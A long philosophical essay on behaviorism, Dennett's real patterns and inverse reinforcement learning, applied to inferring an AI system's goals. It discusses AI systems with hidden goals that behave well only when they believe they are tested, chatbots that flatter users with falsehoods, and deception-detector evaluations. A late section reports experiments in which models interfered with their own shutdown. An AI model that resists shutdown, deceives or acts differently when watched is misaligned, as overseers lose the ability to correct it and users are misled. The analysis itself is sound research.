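Behaviorists could answer that super-Spartan children still cry when they are hurt, and that perhaps this justifies ascribing pain to the species. Putnam then supposed that after millions of years the children are born speaking the adult language and sharing the adult ideology, so they never cry either. Next he imagined that outsiders convert one adult, who begins to groan as ordinary people do and reports that his pains are no worse than before. A behaviorist could now agree that the species feels pain, since one member has shown the natural response. But this implies that if that one man had never lived, it would have been improper to say that any of them felt pain, which Putnam found absurd.

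This answers someone who demands an actual demonstration better than it answers someone who relies on what *would* happen. An X-worlder would groan if he lost his ideology, and that can be true of all of them even if none ever loses it, just as salt in a sealed jar is soluble. So a disposition remains, but its manifestation condition is hard to state without mental terms. A paralyzed man can't wince either, but a doctor can describe the severed nerve in physical terms and say that he would wince if it were intact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no such description is available for an effort of will made on ideological grounds. The X-worlder would groan if he stopped thinking it shameful to show pain, and because that condition is about his mind, the behaviorist can keep the disposition only by giving up the translation into behavior.

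Some behaviorists would reply that the X-worlders are an untestable fantasy, since they act just like people who feel no pain. Putnam agreed that nobody could detect their pain from behavior alone, but answered that their brains could still provide evidence. He imagined scientists who detect a new kind of wave coming from human brains and learn to decode it into a person's unspoken thoughts. If the same code turned the X-worlders' waves into coherent complaints about pain, it would be ridiculous to attribute this to chance. Putnam added that the evidence would still not be conclusive, because scientists might later find a second set of waves in which the X-worlders gloated about fooling them with the first.

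### From pain to goals

Pain suits Putnam's argument because it is a feeling, and Ryle himself classed feelings as occurrences, not dispositions. It is much less clear that a person could *want* something without any tendency to pursue it. In a footnote, though, Putnam extends part of his argument to preference. He writes that we can't predict how a creature would behave from one preference unless we also know its other preferences and its beliefs. He suggests that a preference belongs to the creature's functional organization, the way its internal states work together, which could produce almost any outward behavior depending on the circumstances.

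Like a super-Spartan, an AI with a hidden goal would have a reason for its restraint. If it behaves well only because it believes it is being tested, its behavior so far cannot constitute the goal. Its disposition to act differently in ordinary use, which is already part of its policy, might constitute the goal.

The convert raises a harder problem because his convictions changed, not just his situation. The nearest counterpart for a neural network is further training, which produces a new policy. One can imagine a network that holds back from pursuing some objective on every possible input, but would begin to pursue it after a little training on an unrelated task. Even a complete description of its present policy would not include that behavior, so a definition of goals in terms of the present policy alone would miss this one. But a definition that counted behavior after *any* amount of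 training would be useless, since enough training could give the same network many incompatible aims. The convert is persuasive because so little had to change for him to groan; he already knew how and only had to stop preventing himself.

If even retraining would never make an AI act on a goal, a realist like Fodor might still say that the goal exists, just as the X-worlder's pain does. That pain matters because the X-worlder suffers from it, but a goal that never affects an AI's behavior would have no practical consequences, as Belrose and Pope pointed out.

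### Dispositions to think and feel

Recent dispositionalists adopt Ryle's longer list but don't attempt translation. Eric Schwitzgebel proposed in 2002 that to believe something is to match a stereotype, the cluster of dispositions that people associate with that belief. As Owens explains it, the cluster includes dispositions to act, to reason in certain ways, and to have certain conscious experiences. The match need not be perfect. An excusing condition can explain why a disposition doesn't show, as the super-Spartans' ideology seems to. If a person matches the stereotype only in part, there may be no plain answer to whether he has the belief.

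Owens accepts most of this but rejects the stereotypes. Which dispositions go with a belief depends on everything else the person believes and wants. If a stereotype covers people with strange desires, almost any disposition could belong to it, but if it covers only typical people, it is wrong about those with strange desires. He proposes to describe a person's whole profile of dispositions, and to treat ascriptions of beliefs and desires as ways of describing that profile.

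Owens leaves inner states out of his definition of belief partly because of studies of patients whose brain hemispheres can no longer communicate. One such patient was shown a snowy scene that reached only his right hemisphere and a chicken claw that reached only his left. With his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, he chose a picture of a shovel. He then explained, using the speech centers in his left hemisphere, that people clean out chicken coops with shovels. No single state produced both the choice and the explanation. Owens argues that ordinary brains might also use separate states for acting and for talking, and that if a belief had to be one state that does both, neuroscience might show that nobody has any beliefs. Defining belief as a profile of dispositions avoids that result. Such a profile can also contain a conflict, as it would for a chatbot that described itself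 as honest, sincerely so far as anyone could tell, but regularly told users what they wanted to hear.

A language model clearly has dispositions to act, if producing text and operating software count as acting. Its dispositions to reason may be only partly visible in its output. Some models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a strict behaviorist can count those steps as output. If a model also draws conclusions that it never writes down, a dispositionalist can count those too, but an observer would need evidence from inside the network to know about them.

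Nobody has established that any language model has dispositions to feel. Owens holds that a system with the right behavior but no capacity for experience does not have a mind in the full sense, and he applies this to computers. Ryle's description of vanity suggests a less strict view. He expected the vain man to feel pangs, but he thought them a less direct sign of vanity than boasting. The disagreement affects whether chatbot B can really want approval, but not what B would tell the restaurant owner, because a disposition to lie to him does not require feeling.

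## The man who leaves his umbrella at home: inferring wants when beliefs and abilities are unknown

Ryle could not explain the vain man's boasting without the word "thinks". In books published in 1957, Chisholm (*Perceiving*) and Peter Geach turned this dependence on belief into a general objection to behaviorism.

Suppose a man walks out under dark clouds and leaves his umbrella at home. He may not mind getting wet, or he may want to stay dry but expect the clouds to pass. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a desire to stay dry disposes people to carry umbrellas only if they believe it might rain, and that belief disposes them to carry umbrellas only if they want to stay dry. A behaviorist therefore can't define the desire by what people do without mentioning the belief, or define the belief without mentioning the desire. The same problem arises with Chatbot B. If it wants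 approval but believes the restaurant owner admires bluntness, it will tell him the truth, just as A would.

### Jones and his aunt

Chisholm tried to solve this problem for the behaviorists. He thought that, of all the attitudes, they had the best chance of defining expectation, and he imagined a man named Jones who expects to meet his aunt at the railroad station within twenty-five minutes. A behaviorist might say that Jones's body is in a state that would be satisfied if he met her there, or upset if he didn't. Psychologists could perhaps define the satisfaction as reinforcement and the upset as shock.

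But Jones might meet his aunt and mistake her for somebody else, which would not satisfy the state. So the behaviorist adds that Jones must recognize her. Jones might also believe that the railroad station is the bus terminal, so meeting her there could surprise him. He might not bother to look for her, or he might find something at the station that he wants more. Each repair brings another belief, perception or desire into the definition. Chisholm allowed that the simplest expectations of infants and animals might be an exception.

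He made a similar complaint about the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who had proposed that a man believes a statement if he acts in ways that would tend to satisfy his desires if the statement were true. Some people have gone over Niagara Falls wishing to survive and believing, correctly, that the water at the bottom is deep. Going over the falls was still a poor way to survive, so Braithwaite's definition would imply that they didn't believe the water was deep. The definition did not allow for people who hold a belief but plan badly.

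This circularity makes it impossible to translate mental words into behavioral terms one at a time. According to the encyclopedia, a behaviorist could try to define them all together.

### One definition for both states

David Lewis showed how to do this in 1972, using a device that he took from Frank Ramsey. It starts with a small theory in ordinary words. The belief that it will rain tends to arise when someone sees dark clouds. The desire to stay dry tends to arise when someone puts on a good suit. Together they tend to make that person take an umbrella, and neither does so alone. Now replace the belief with *x* and the desire with *y* throughout, and call the result T(*x*, *y*):

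Seeing dark clouds tends to cause *x*, and putting on a good suit tends to cause *y*. Together, *x* and *y* tend to cause a person to take an umbrella, but neither tends to do so alone.

With "∃*x*" for "there is a state *x* such that", the definitions are:

S believes that it will rain if and only if ∃*x* ∃*y* (T(*x*, *y*) and S is in *x*).

S wants to stay dry if and only if ∃*x* ∃*y* (T(*x*, *y*) and S is in *y*).

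The only mental word on the right-hand side of either definition is "seeing", which a fuller version would replace with light reaching the eyes. Without the clauses about clouds and suits, *x* and *y* could change places. A serious version would also have to cover most of a person's other states, since a man who wants to stay dry may still leave his umbrella behind if he thinks it has a hole.

Philosophers usually connect this method with functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever inner state has a certain pattern of causes and effects. Schlosser's *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable* argues that behaviorists can use it too. On his account, *x* and *y* can stand for whatever in the person underlies dispositions to behave (their causal bases). He thinks functionalists and behaviorists then disagree only about representation. Functionalists hold that the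 inner states represent things, while behaviorists ascribe beliefs and desires to the whole person and deny that anything inside represents them.

Not much is left of logical behaviorism after this repair, because two men who would act alike in every possible situation can now differ in what they believe and want. Suppose the first man has one state that responds to clouds and a second state that responds to suits. In the other man, a single tangle of processes produces the same conduct, and nothing in it plays the part of *x* or *y*. The definitions ascribe the belief and the desire only to the first man. Someone could loosen the idea of a state until the tangle counted as having both states, but then we would learn very little from the method about what is inside. Anyone who accepts the strict form of the method has to look at the weights of chatbots A and B, as well as their policies,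 before deciding what they want.

Schlosser rejects behaviorism because many goals are too abstract to match any particular behavior. Someone who has just decided to take a master's degree in law may not yet know how to go about it. Schlosser thinks only a representation of the outcome could make this an intention to study law. A dispositionalist can reply that the person is now disposed to find out how, for example by reading about courses. This reply is plausible for most real cases, but it again relies on what the person thinks would help.

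### Planners and rewards

The umbrella problem also has a mathematical form in inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer from an agent's behavior what reward it pursues. Researchers usually assume that the agent chooses the best action, or at least tends to. But people depart from rationality in systematic ways, so *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what happens without that assumption.

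In their setup, a reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner p is a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. It contains everything that comes between wanting and doing, including skill, bias and false belief. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if

p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann's basic theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. They call this proof trivial, but the theorem means that a policy alone doesn't rule out any reward function.

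In the umbrella case, suppose the man faces two situations, dark clouds and a clear sky, and can either take his umbrella or leave it. His policy is to leave it in both situations. A natural explanation is that he would like to stay dry but is lazy. Suppose that under clouds his reward is 0.5 for taking the umbrella and −0.3 for leaving it, and under a clear sky it is −0.1 for taking it and 0 for leaving it. His planner is lazy, so he takes the umbrella only if that would earn him over 1 point more than leaving it. Taking it would gain him only 0.8 under clouds and would lose him 0.1 under a clear sky, so he leaves it both times.

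Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy. The first combines a reward of zero for everything with an indifferent planner, which returns π whatever the reward is. The second combines a greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function R_π that gives 1 point for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. On this account, the man is perfectly rational and wants to do what he does. The third combines −R_π with an anti-greedy planner, which picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, so the man always does what he least wants to do.

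They also show how to reverse the reward in any explanation. For any planner p, define its negative by −p(R) = p(−R). If (p, R) fits the policy π, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so (−p, −R) fits it too. Applied to the lazy man, this gives someone who wants to get wet and takes his umbrella only if leaving it would be better by more than 1 point.

| Planner | Reward under clouds (take / leave) | Reward under a clear sky (take / leave) | What a faultless planner would do with this reward |
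|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | 0.5 / −0.3 | −0.1 / 0 | Take it under clouds, leave it under a clear sky |
| Negative of lazy | −0.5 / 0.3 | 0.1 / 0 | Leave it under clouds, take it under a clear sky |
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Anything |
| Greedy | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | Always leave it |
| Anti-greedy | 0 / −1 | 0 / −1 | Always take it |

All five pairs produce the same policy.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

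Some of these explanations are silly, and one way to try to rule them out is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea using Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length of the shortest program that produces a given output.

Anyone who has a compatible pair can compute the policy by running the planner on the reward function. This takes only a short extra instruction, so for some small constant *c*,

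K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + *c*.

A few lines of code are also enough to build each degenerate pair from the policy. For the indifferent planner with zero reward, this means that

K(indifferent, 0) ≤ K(π) + *c*′ ≤ K(p, R) + *c* + *c*′.

So no explanation of the man, however sensible, can be much simpler than saying that he wants nothing and merely carries out his policy. Reversing the reward adds only two minus signs to an explanation, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether he wants to stay dry or get wet.

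At best, a good explanation is about as simple as the bad ones. The shortest description of a chess program's policy may well be a search through possible moves plus a rule for scoring positions. If so, the sensible pair is about as simple as the degenerate pairs. But a pair in which the program aims to lose and chooses moves that serve that aim extremely badly is about as simple too.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that, for humans, the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones because it has to specify how far each choice falls short of what the person wants. In one anchoring experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include the size of that error for each product. The claim about complexity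 is a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined a sensible explanation.

Their result also depends on the programming language. In a specially designed language, the character "0" could stand for the sensible pair while every other pair needed a very long program. Complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as one likes. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the few operations they use, such as picking the action with the highest reward, have short programs. Ordinary languages meet this condition, but which languages count as reasonable is an open question. Even the special language wouldn't let us find the sensible pair by simplicity alone, because its designer would have to know that pair already.

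People often agree about what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, such as what counts as a mistake. Those assumptions work fairly well for interpreting other people, but nobody knows how well they work for interpreting a neural network.

### Nothing left to observe

The theorem assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy. The five explanations of the man with the umbrella predict the same behavior in every situation, so watching him for longer can't distinguish them. In Santos-Grueiro's result about testing, by contrast, one more test might have distinguished the rival hypotheses.

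More observation does help if the observer can assume that the agent is rational. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered an experimenter who can choose an agent's environments, as a psychologist might put a mouse into different mazes. If the agent always acts optimally and cares about some outcomes more than others, the experimenter can work out its reward function from a fairly small number of well-chosen environments, except for the units and the zero point. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) can't be told apart, but they differ only in the way that Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures do.

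Even a familiar kind of irrationality can spoil this inference. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies agents who discount the future in ways that make them change their minds, as people often do. In one example, a reward *t* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *t*) of its value. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the results 30. Before buying, the agent values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is more than the 0 for going home. Once the agent is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

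Someone who buys a gym membership and never exercises may want to be fit but fail to follow through, or may never have wanted to be fit. Skalse and Abate prove that the behavior of such agents doesn't generally contain enough information to work out which policy would be best for them, even if the observer knows exactly how they discount future rewards.

### What changes when the planner improves

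The last column of the table suggests why a goal reductionist should care which of the five stories is true, even if the man always leaves his umbrella at home and would do so whatever happened. If he became less lazy but kept the same reward, he would start taking his umbrella under clouds if he wanted to stay dry, or in fine weather if he wanted to get wet. If he wanted to do exactly what he already did, his behavior wouldn't change.

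Developers regularly change the planners of AI systems by training them further or giving them more computing power. Faster computers alone would completely change the choices of Belrose and Pope's hospital planner. For a similar reason, Armstrong and Mindermann say that researchers often want to learn a person's reward function instead of copying the person's policy. A machine that has to do better than the person, or work in a new environment, needs information about what the person was trying to achieve.

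A behaviorist can account for part of this. If computing power counts as part of the situation, the whole policy already includes what the system would do with more of it. Further training is harder to account for because it produces a new policy, as it would for the network that resembled Putnam's converted X-worlder. It is also unclear which training counts as improving the planner. If the man starts taking his umbrella on cloudy days after a course in self-discipline, one observer may say that he has got better at staying dry, and another that the course has changed what he wants. But they could have made different predictions before the course, and so could two engineers who disagreed about a chatbot's goal. One might expect extra training in mathematics to make the chatbot flatter people more skillfully, while the other might expect no such effect.

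Looking inside the agent might also settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. Perhaps she wants Bob's money and thinks, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and thinks, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand. If Alice were a program, her code might show whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above one half or below it. But the reader would still have to be sure that a variable named "chance of winning" really estimates that, and the numbers inside a neural network aren't labeled.

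### Lack of skill or lack of will

The man may also have gone out without his umbrella because he couldn't find it. Ability is a third unknown, alongside belief and desire, and it makes an AI's goals hard to judge by its success, because a system that fails at a task may be unable to do it or may not be trying.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by measuring ability first. They gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tasks with three to five simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each reading was off by a random amount, typically about 10% of the block's height, so a careful model would measure every block several times.

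The researchers also asked each model, as a separate task, just to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower task in which the model made errors of this size and always picked the two blocks that it estimated to be highest. This gave the score that the model should reach if it used its full ability. Their measure of goal-directedness is

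GD = (actual score − random score) / (full-ability score − random score).

To take made-up results, two blocks picked at random have an average total height of 15 cm. If a model's measuring skill should get it to 17.2 cm but its towers average 16.1 cm, its goal-directedness is 1.1/2.2, or 0.5. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it does as well as its clumsiness allows. (Other ways to measure goal-directedness, which look at how well a goal fits behavior, don't all make this correction.)

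Everitt and colleagues ran each task 30 times per model for each number of blocks. Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each of five blocks once, and one reading was 11.32 cm, which is higher than any block could be. It wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. Longer conversations did not explain the drop. Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter, which is some evidence that the results depended on willingness as well as skill.

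These models are now old, and the tasks were simple. The method also assumes that the models try hard on the separate tasks, because it treats their performance there as their ability. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it requires short tasks to demand less goal-directedness than long ones. A model that held back equally on both would score 1 and look merely unskilled. A low score is also ambiguous, because a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal. It may care about brevity, for example, since the researchers note that developers may have trained models to keep their output short. The score measures how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions, but not what other goals it may have.

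### Two missing legs

Observers can often make a safe guess about what an animal wants. A dog that creeps toward unattended food probably wants to eat it, so its behavior is evidence of what it believes about the food and about who is watching. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two helps to infer the third. They argue that researchers lack two of the three for language models, because they are unsure both what a model believes and what drives it has, if any.

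A model's beliefs are hard to establish because they seem to change easily with the prompt. In a widely used honesty test, researchers tell a model that it is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and that there has been a security breach. The president then asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as if writing a story. If it believed the exercise was fiction, its false answer is no better evidence of a wish to deceive than an actor's lines are.

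Smith and colleagues found that most of the Google models they asked rated prompts from this test as much less likely to occur in real use than prompts from real users. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person who had written such a prompt, it very often answered "AI safety researcher". Gemini nearly always dropped the character it was playing when told that it could stop. But when a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese company's model, it was hard to convince otherwise. The researchers suspect that the prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case a false statement about its identity would be an honest mistake.

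They recommend looking at models that act as well as talk, since a model's actions can contradict what it says. They also doubt that there is always an exact answer about what someone believes. If someone has left a keycard at home, we could say he believes that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or just somewhere in the house. Several of these descriptions may predict his behavior equally well, and perhaps none is uniquely correct. This uncertainty is modest compared with not knowing whether a model wants to deceive anyone.

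### The models that interfered with their own shutdown

A dispute in 2025 concerned the unknown beliefs and abilities of AI models. Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, gave models a series of simple mathematics problems in a simulated computer environment. After the third problem, the model received a warning that the machine would shut down when the model requested the next one. According to TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts*, the instructions also included a request to allow the shutdown. OpenAI's codex-mini interfered with the shutdown in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1, while models from Anthropic, Google and xAI never did. Hackread's *ChatGPT o3 Resists Shutdown Despite Instructions, Study Claims* reports that without the instruction to allow shutdown, Claude 3.7 Sonnet interfered in 3 of 100 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro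 in 9.

One explanation is that the models wanted to keep running. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, proposed that the cause was conflicting instructions. The models were told to solve the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing, without being told which mattered more. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the reward might be for staying on, or it might be for finishing the task, with a planner that handled conflicting instructions badly.

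The two men built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. Their standard was stricter than Palisade's. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, so even trying to hand in its answers early counted as a failure. With no advance instruction about shutdown, Gemini complied in 7% of runs. Compliance rose to 84% with an advance instruction to comply with a shutdown, and to 100% when the instructions also stated that this took priority over everything else. It stayed at 100% even when the instructions added that a newer model would replace Gemini and that the machine would be wiped. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs with the clarified instructions.

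These figures are evidence against a strong drive to survive, but they fit a weak one that a firm order can override. Rajamanoharan and Nanda therefore also tried a version in which the shutdown came only after the model had finished its task. The model would then still have a reason to resist if it wanted to stay on, but not if it wanted only to finish. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and the two OpenAI models complied in all 500 runs each. This is better evidence than the clarified instructions, because the two explanations predict different behavior. It is not conclusive, because Gemini often suggested in its written reasoning that the setup might be a trick or a puzzle. If it believed that nothing would shut it down, it had no reason to resist even if it wanted to survive.

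Palisade ran its own follow-up tests at about the same time, varying the wording of the instruction and whether it appeared in the user's message or the system's standing instructions. Clearer instructions greatly increased compliance but did not eliminate the interference. The DeepMind team then tried Palisade's wordings in its version of the test and found that they worked less well than its own wordings. A member of Palisade later wrote that he and Nanda agreed that the main cause was something like a drive to complete the task, not a general wish to survive.

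One critic of the DeepMind analysis argued that a drive to complete tasks is worrying enough on its own, because almost any task gives a capable system a reason to avoid being turned off. The system could work out that reason afresh in every conversation, without a lasting goal of its own. Nanda answered that the source of the goal matters a great deal. If a model takes its goals from its instructions, developers can also use instructions to set limits, such as always allowing shutdown, and he expected this to become easier as models got better at understanding instructions. An instruction might not override a goal that the model brought into every conversation. The clarified wording worked in every run of one mathematics test, but he and Rajamanoharan did not claim that it would work elsewhere.

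## Dennett's noisy bar codes: when a pattern in behavior is real

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that many different combinations of wants and planning errors fit any given policy. Daniel Dennett had long accepted something similar about people. He thought two observers could ascribe different beliefs and desires to the same person, with no fact about which observer was right. He still held that beliefs and desires are real, and his argument starts from how people predict things.

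### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagined playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. One way, which he called the physical stance, is to trace the electricity through the machine until it prints a reply. This would work in principle, but nobody could do the calculations. In practice, people use the physical stance mostly for breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer will do nothing because it isn't plugged in. Someone who has the program can instead take the design stance, following the program's instructions by hand and ignoring what the machine is made of. This works only if the machine isn't malfunctioning.

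By 1971 the best chess programs were too complicated for even their designers to predict in this way. An opponent's best hope was to ask which move would be most rational, given the rules, the aim of checkmate and the machine's information about the board. This is the intentional stance. It means treating a thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will do whatever serves those wants. Such predictions fail if the machine breaks down, and also if its program has a weakness. (Researchers have since based formal measures of goal-directedness on this stance.)

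At that time Dennett said only that the method worked, whatever one called the things one ascribed. Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) went further and held that having beliefs is just being a system whose behavior the intentional stance reliably predicts. This seems to count everything as a believer, even a lectern, which stays where it would stay if it believed it was at the center of the civilized world and wanted to remain there. Dennett replied that we already knew the lectern would stay put, and chose the belief and the desire to fit. With a chess computer, by contrast, the intentional stance gives us predictions that we have no other practical way to make.

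### What the Martians miss

Robert Nozick objected that what is practical depends on who is predicting. Suppose Martians understood people as completely as engineers understand thermostats. They could compute the movement of every particle on Wall Street and predict the closing Dow Jones average days in advance, without ascribing a belief to anyone. It seems that people would then have beliefs only from the point of view of less clever observers.

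Dennett answered that these Martians would be missing something objective. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians predict the exact motions of his fingers on the telephone and vibrations of his vocal cords. But he could have dialed with another finger or worded the order differently, with the same effect on the market. A Martian could compute each of those alternatives separately but would lack the one description that covers them all.

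Dennett also imagined a prediction contest between a human and the Martian. Mrs. Gardner answers the telephone and says, "You're coming home early?" She asks whether the caller is bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up some wine. The human listener predicts that a car will arrive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after computing the whole journey, including the braking that prevents a collision at one intersection. It can't understand how the human made the prediction.

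Engineers can predict a chatbot's behavior roughly as the Martians predict the stockbroker's, one prompt at a time, because running the network gives the exact probability of every possible next token. But engineers can't tell from running it on one prompt whether a flattering reply would have been just as flattering if the user had written in French.

### Nine hundred dots

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett tried to say exactly when a regularity like this exists. He printed six small pictures, or frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The program that printed them was supposed to make every row run ten black, ten white, ten black and so on, forming five black squares side by side, a pattern he called bar code. But the program also added random errors, or noise. One frame was almost perfect, two had 25% noise, and in another the noise hid the squares completely, so readers had to take his word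 that the same program had printed it.

Suppose someone wants to send one of these frames to a friend. She can list the color of every dot, which takes 900 bits, one for each dot. This list is the bit map, and it works for any picture. Or she can send the rule and add the exceptions, such as dots 57 and 88. Dennett's criterion is that a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone can find that description. He based this criterion on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, under which a series is random if no program much shorter than the series can produce it.

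Dennett did not work out the lengths, but we can estimate them with a few assumptions. If we assume the rule takes 50 bits, stating how many dots are wrong might take another 10. Ten bits are also enough to identify any one dot, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, which is more than the number of dots. If nine dots are wrong, the message takes 50 + 10 + 9 × 10 = 150 bits, a sixth of the bit map's length.

If a quarter of the dots are wrong, naming all 225 of them takes 2,250 bits, so the message is much longer than the bit map even though anyone can see the squares. But there is a more efficient method. The sender and her friend can number all the possible sets of 225 dots in advance, and she can then send the number of the right set. This takes

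log₂ C(900, 225) ≈ 725 bits,

where C(900, 225) is the number of ways to choose 225 dots out of 900. The whole message then takes about 785 bits.

| Wrong dots | Rule, naming each wrong dot | Rule, numbering the set of wrong dots | Bit map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (1%) | 150 bits | 130 bits | 900 bits |
| 90 (10%) | 960 bits | 478 bits | 900 bits |
| 225 (25%) | 2,310 bits | 785 bits | 900 bits |
| 450 (50%) | 4,560 bits | 955 bits | 900 bits |

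So bar code is still a real pattern at 25% noise, though someone who knew only the clumsier method would conclude that it wasn't. At 50% noise, the rule predicts the dots no better than a coin toss, so sending it wastes bits.

Dennett pointed out that naming each frame and sending only its name, such as the letter F, would not always shorten the message. A general system would need a name for every possible picture of 900 dots, and in the worst case such a name is as long as the bit map.

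### A chess player with nothing to hide

Dennett's next example was the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At every tick, each cell updates according to how many of its eight neighbors are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it turns on or stays on. Otherwise it turns off or stays off. This one rule is enough to compute the future of the whole grid exactly.

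Some arrangements of cells are worth naming. A group of five cells called a glider changes shape and returns to its original shape after four ticks, one cell farther along a diagonal. Another arrangement, called an eater, can destroy a glider in four ticks. Someone who thinks about gliders and eaters can make predictions much faster than someone who computes every cell, but less reliably, because stray cells may interfere.

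In principle, one could build a general-purpose computer on the grid, using about 10¹³ cells, and have it play chess. An onlooker who realized it was playing chess could predict the next stream of gliders by working out a good move. Anyone else would have to compute the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks.

Someone could watch the grid for years without noticing the aim of checkmate, even though nothing is hidden behind the cells. Similarly, developers who can read every weight in a network may still fail to notice a goal.

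### Brown, Jones and Ella

Dennett imagined two men who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern, such as a bar code, and allows for many errors when deciding what odds to take. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so his rule is more complicated but is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones replies that his own is much easier to use, which lets him place more bets, and that he is getting just as rich. Dennett saw no need to say that only one of the patterns exists.

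He then supposed that the two men interpret a woman named Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, but sometimes make different predictions. Brown may foresee her suicide when Jones does not, while Jones may better predict what she orders in a restaurant. Each puts his mistakes down to noise he had allowed for. Dennett thought that if they do equally well over the years, and neither can find anything in his mistakes that would improve his account, there might be no deeper fact about which of them has described Ella's real beliefs and desires, and even her suicide would not settle the question.

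Dennett granted that a closer look at Ella just before her death would have favored Brown, but said that this would mean giving up the intentional stance for the details of her brain and body, which both men had chosen to ignore. This is a fair answer about what exists, but it gives little help in deciding whom to trust. A count of errors gives a missed suicide the same weight as a missed lobster, while Ella's doctor would care more about the suicide. Dennett did list the danger of errors among the things that affect which pattern people choose to use.

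Not every interpretation is acceptable on this view. If someone can defend his account only by saying that Ella mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, he is just wrong. Dennett also expected that radically different interpretations would hardly ever work equally well for creatures as complex as people. A simple thermostat could equally well control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so not much about the thermostat itself makes its states about heat. If it could also recognize shivering people, buy fuel and use some facts about Winnipeg in December, it would be hard to imagine any other job that suited it. But this helps less in deciding whether a chatbot's goal is to help users or to please them, because both goals usually call for the same replies.

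### Two goals in one record

Suppose a chatbot has had 10,000 conversations, and in each it either told the user something unwelcome or softened it. A bit map of these choices takes 10,000 bits. One engineer describes the chatbot as aiming to help and gets 500 conversations wrong. Her colleague describes it as aiming for approval and gets a different 500 wrong. Specifying which 500 conversations are exceptions takes about 2,860 bits in either case. Even with a few hundred more bits to state the goal, both descriptions are far shorter than the bit map, so both patterns are real by Dennett's criterion.

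The engineers might agree on what the chatbot would do in every possible situation and disagree only about which replies express its goal and which are lapses. In a footnote, Dennett recalled a similar case in which two people predict the same behavior from a machine but take it to be running different programs, and so disagree about when it makes errors. He wrote that the question of which program it really is "has no answer". As long as the chatbot doesn't change, the engineers' disagreement is harmless, because neither will be surprised by what it does. If it is trained further, one of them might turn out to be a better guide to its behavior, as might also happen in the case of the man who leaves his umbrella at home.

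The case is different if the engineers' descriptions fit the record equally well but predict different answers to the man who has put his savings into a failing restaurant. The chatbot's policy already determines what it would tell him, or at least how probable each answer is. So even if there is no deeper fact about what the chatbot wants, there can still be a fact about whether it would lie.

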